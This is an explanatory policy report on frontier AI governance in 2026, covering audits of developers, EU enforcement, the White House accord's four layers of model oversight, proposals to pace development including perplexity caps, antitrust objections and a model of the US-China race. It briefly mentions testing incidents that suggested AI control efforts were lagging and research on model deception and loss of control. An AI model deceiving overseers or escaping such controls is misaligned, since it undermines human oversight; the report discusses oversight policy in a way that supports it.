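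Auditing every flagship before release would require far more people. If each audit took three weeks, as METR's work on o3 did, a single team would need 57 weeks to audit the 19 flagships that the two companies release in a year, leaving no time for models from Google or Meta.

An audit of the company's procedures stays valid longer than an audit of its models. An auditor can check once a year whether staff follow the safety policy and whether executives overrule them, even if the models change every month. The auditor could also pick a few of the 11 releases without warning and reconstruct what the company tested and when. A developer would have a reason to document all its models properly if it didn't know which ones the auditor would choose.

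The European Union can use its strongest powers over AI models at any time, without waiting for a scheduled audit. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). But some lawyers argue that the law's exemption for research covers tests inside a company, The Next Web reported in October. If they are right, the Commission may have to wait until a model is on sale to evaluate it, when a fast developer is already preparing the next one.

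METR explains that Europe's code of practice for the same law tells developers to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A developer whose models reach a new level every few months must keep defining new levels and tests for them.

Lawmaking takes longer than any of these deadlines. In June 2026, Amodei judged that governments' early actions on AI were at least a year behind its progress, or about 11 flagship releases at Anthropic's pace. The state laws may not last, because the White House has proposed a national framework that would override them, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, a machine-generated summary in a database of AI policies. The framework was still a proposal in July 2026.

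### Which developers the rules reach

The American state laws mainly target large private companies. New York's law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which leaves out most startups. California's threshold is 10²⁶ training operations, and most of the 2026 Claude models seem to fall below it. The models in South Korea's national contest also fall below it, because a team that used its whole six-month supply of chips on one model would reach only about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

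The EU's AI Act reaches further, covering any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever that company is based. It exempts open-weight models from some documentation requirements unless they pose "systemic risk", which the Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The same Korean model would narrowly exceed that threshold. A model that a government builds only for its own military or security services can fall outside the Act entirely.

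Enforcement is harder against a foreign developer that publishes its weights. The Commission could fine Moonshot and stop it from selling access to Kimi K3 in Europe, but it couldn't recall copies already downloaded. The fine might also be small. The maximum is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with less than €500 million in turnover would owe at most €15 million. Regulators have more influence over the European cloud providers and businesses that run such models, which have offices and customers to lose.

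Voluntary commitments cover even fewer of these developers. METR compared the policies of 12 companies. None is Chinese, but two, Naver in South Korea and G42 in the UAE, take part in state programmes.

Regulators can still learn something about open models from tests of closed ones. If an open-weight model will match today's best closed model in a few months, a danger found in the closed model is an early warning about the open one. UK AI Security Institute researchers, using other groups' data, estimated the gap at four to eight months in 2025. Raschka's estimate for December 2026 was about three months, which leaves regulators less time to act.

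### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence calls for developers to supervise themselves more closely but doesn't limit how fast they work. President Trump and six executives signed it on September 29, 2026, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

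The accord describes four layers of control. Internal controls should monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and deployment. A team inside the company should check that those controls work and that staff fix any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should also check them. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from everyone involved and make sure the company acts on them.

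The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord carries no penalties and creates no new legal requirements, though it mentions that laws might follow. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. In Gan's model of the race, an accord like this makes AI safer but slightly speeds up development.

Much of the accord describes what the companies were already doing. The signatories had adopted several of the practices before they signed (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). The board committee could make the most difference, because it would give safety staff a way around the executives who set launch dates. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months earlier (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution"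 crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A committee that heard such warnings directly could delay a launch, if its members were willing to accept the consequences.

Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as sufficient, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### Proposals to limit the pace

By September 2026, senior people at the leading companies were asking for limits on their own industry. They increasingly believed that no company could safely slow the race alone, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called racing ahead at all costs "absurd". His warning came days after OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra (Fortune, 2026). The formal models predict this behavior, because a company can want a limit for everyone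 and still gain from releasing its own model while there is none. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic that week, wrote that neither company was acting responsibly.

Amodei proposed three steps. Embedded evaluators come first, because nobody can enforce a limit without knowing what companies are doing. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked. The last step is an agreement with authoritarian governments, including China's.

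Amodei gives two reasons for proposing this now and not in 2023. AI has advanced much faster since the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors, and the incidents during testing suggested that efforts to control it were falling behind. He also thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He argues that an extra year or two spent studying today's models could greatly reduce the risk, and Gan's case for delay rests on the same assumption.

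The international step has several levels. The easiest is a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release is harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself is harder still. The hardest is a broad limit on the pace of development. Huamani and Chan report that Amodei compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

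In November, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He still considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, but hardly argues for it. The case for pacing instead of stopping depends on that belief.

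OpenAI had been moving in a similar direction. Its *AI progress and recommendations* suggested that frontier developers should agree on shared safety principles, and raised the question of whether the field should slow down as it approaches self-improving AI. Altman and Pachocki later called for an international body that could slow development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*.

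On November 30, Altman and Brockman made a more specific proposal. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that they suggested setting the limits by *perplexity*, an idea that came from Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and is another way of expressing pretraining loss. Roughly, a model that gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and a better model that gives it a one-in-three chance has a perplexity of 3.

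A company can measure a model's perplexity, which indicates how well it predicts text, during pretraining, before anyone has used the model. A limit based on perplexity could therefore cover models that never go on sale, which a rule based on release dates would miss.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4. He published the company's figures and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which improves a model after perplexity is measured.

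The record supports Kaplan's first objection. A limit on perplexity would have let through most of the gains from reasoning models in 2024. It might also have stopped OpenAI for little reason in early 2026, when its models' loss fell sharply but capability indexes did not rise to match. Combining perplexity and capability tests would be harder to game, but somebody would have to run the tests on every internal model, and testers are already short of time.

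### The antitrust dispute

If AI posed no danger, an agreement between developers to slow releases would be a cartel, which competition law exists to prevent. In Zhang and colleagues' release game, a cartel releases models less often than competing developers do, and even the competing developers release fewer than would be best for society.

American courts have also refused to accept safety as a reason to restrict competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from badly designed buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, ruling that only Congress could decide that competition was too dangerous.

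Amodei wants the US government to give frontier developers a narrow waiver so that they can coordinate. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a waiver before working on safety. Both may be right, because they are talking about different steps. A company can admit evaluators, run longer tests or publish its methods without asking anyone, but it would take a serious legal risk by agreeing with rivals on when to release a model. Constantin (2026) adds in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that there is nobody in Europe to ask for such a waiver, so American permission might not protect a company that sells there.

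On September 18, 2026, less than a week after Altman endorsed the plan, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). Public statements are weak evidence of a secret deal, and the companies kept releasing models. Still, such a lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage even harmless talks about safety.

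Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, opposes the waiver for a different reason. He has said publicly that a few powerful companies in one country would set the standards and the speed for everyone else. Most antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) also opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could specify which safety information companies may share, but it wouldn't let them fix release dates.

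A law would avoid most of the problem. If Congress set the same limit for every developer, companies would have to obey it and would not need an agreement with one another. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute suggested to Huamani and Chan that governments could also make developers responsible for more of the harm their models cause, or limit the electricity and water that data centres may use.

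### Whose interests a slowdown would serve

Critics also distrust the people asking for limits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't want Amodei to decide what to do about it. Anthropic was winning the race and about to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, goes further and says his warnings conveniently crush his competitors.

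The suspicion is reasonable, but it applies to some rules much more than to others. Fixed costs favour large companies. Anthropic can easily afford a $2 million cybersecurity test that a startup would struggle to pay for, so requiring one before every release would protect the leaders. New York's revenue threshold is a simple way to limit that effect. A cap on capability would instead hold back the leader first and let everyone else catch up. South Korea's frontier programme would benefit, since the models it is trying to match would improve more slowly. Anthropic would lose some of its lead under a cap, though a leader that expected to be overtaken might still welcome one.

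Gomez and Sacks have interests of their own, since Gomez's company, Cohere, competes with the companies that would write the standards, and Sacks works for an administration that prefers light regulation. Sacks dismissed Amodei's ideas as a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues. Kahn (2026) pointed out in reply, in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, that many industries thrive under safety regulation. Aviation is the obvious example, and Nick Reese, a former technology official at the Department of Homeland Security, used it too. But an aircraft model stays in service for decades, so its maker can spread the cost of certification over many years of sales, whereas a frontier model has only months. AI regulators would therefore need a much faster process than aviation's to keep the burden on developers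 from being heavier.

### Rivals abroad

The Trump administration objects to a slowdown mainly because China might not slow down. Wachter considers the necessary cooperation between governments "highly unrealistic" at present. Amodei replies that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. He also wants to keep American controls on chip exports, and welcomes a new hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other.

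Whether the reply works depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American progress. Suppose they are three months behind and would keep their full speed even if American developers slowed by a fifth. The Americans would then lose a fifth of a month of their lead every month, and China would catch up after 15 months. By then, the slowdown would have gained three months for safety work. A gentler slowdown would last longer, but the total gain can't exceed the original lead, so it would still be three months, far short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

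The result changes if Chinese developers get most of their progress from American work. The simple version of Gan's model assumes that a follower gets 80% of its speed from the leader, a figure based on a guess, and that it learns less as the lead shrinks. Under these assumptions, the same slowdown would shrink a three-month lead to about two and a quarter months. The lead would then stop shrinking, because the follower would have slowed down too. American developers could continue at the slower pace for years without being overtaken. After five years at that pace, they would have gained a year for safety work.
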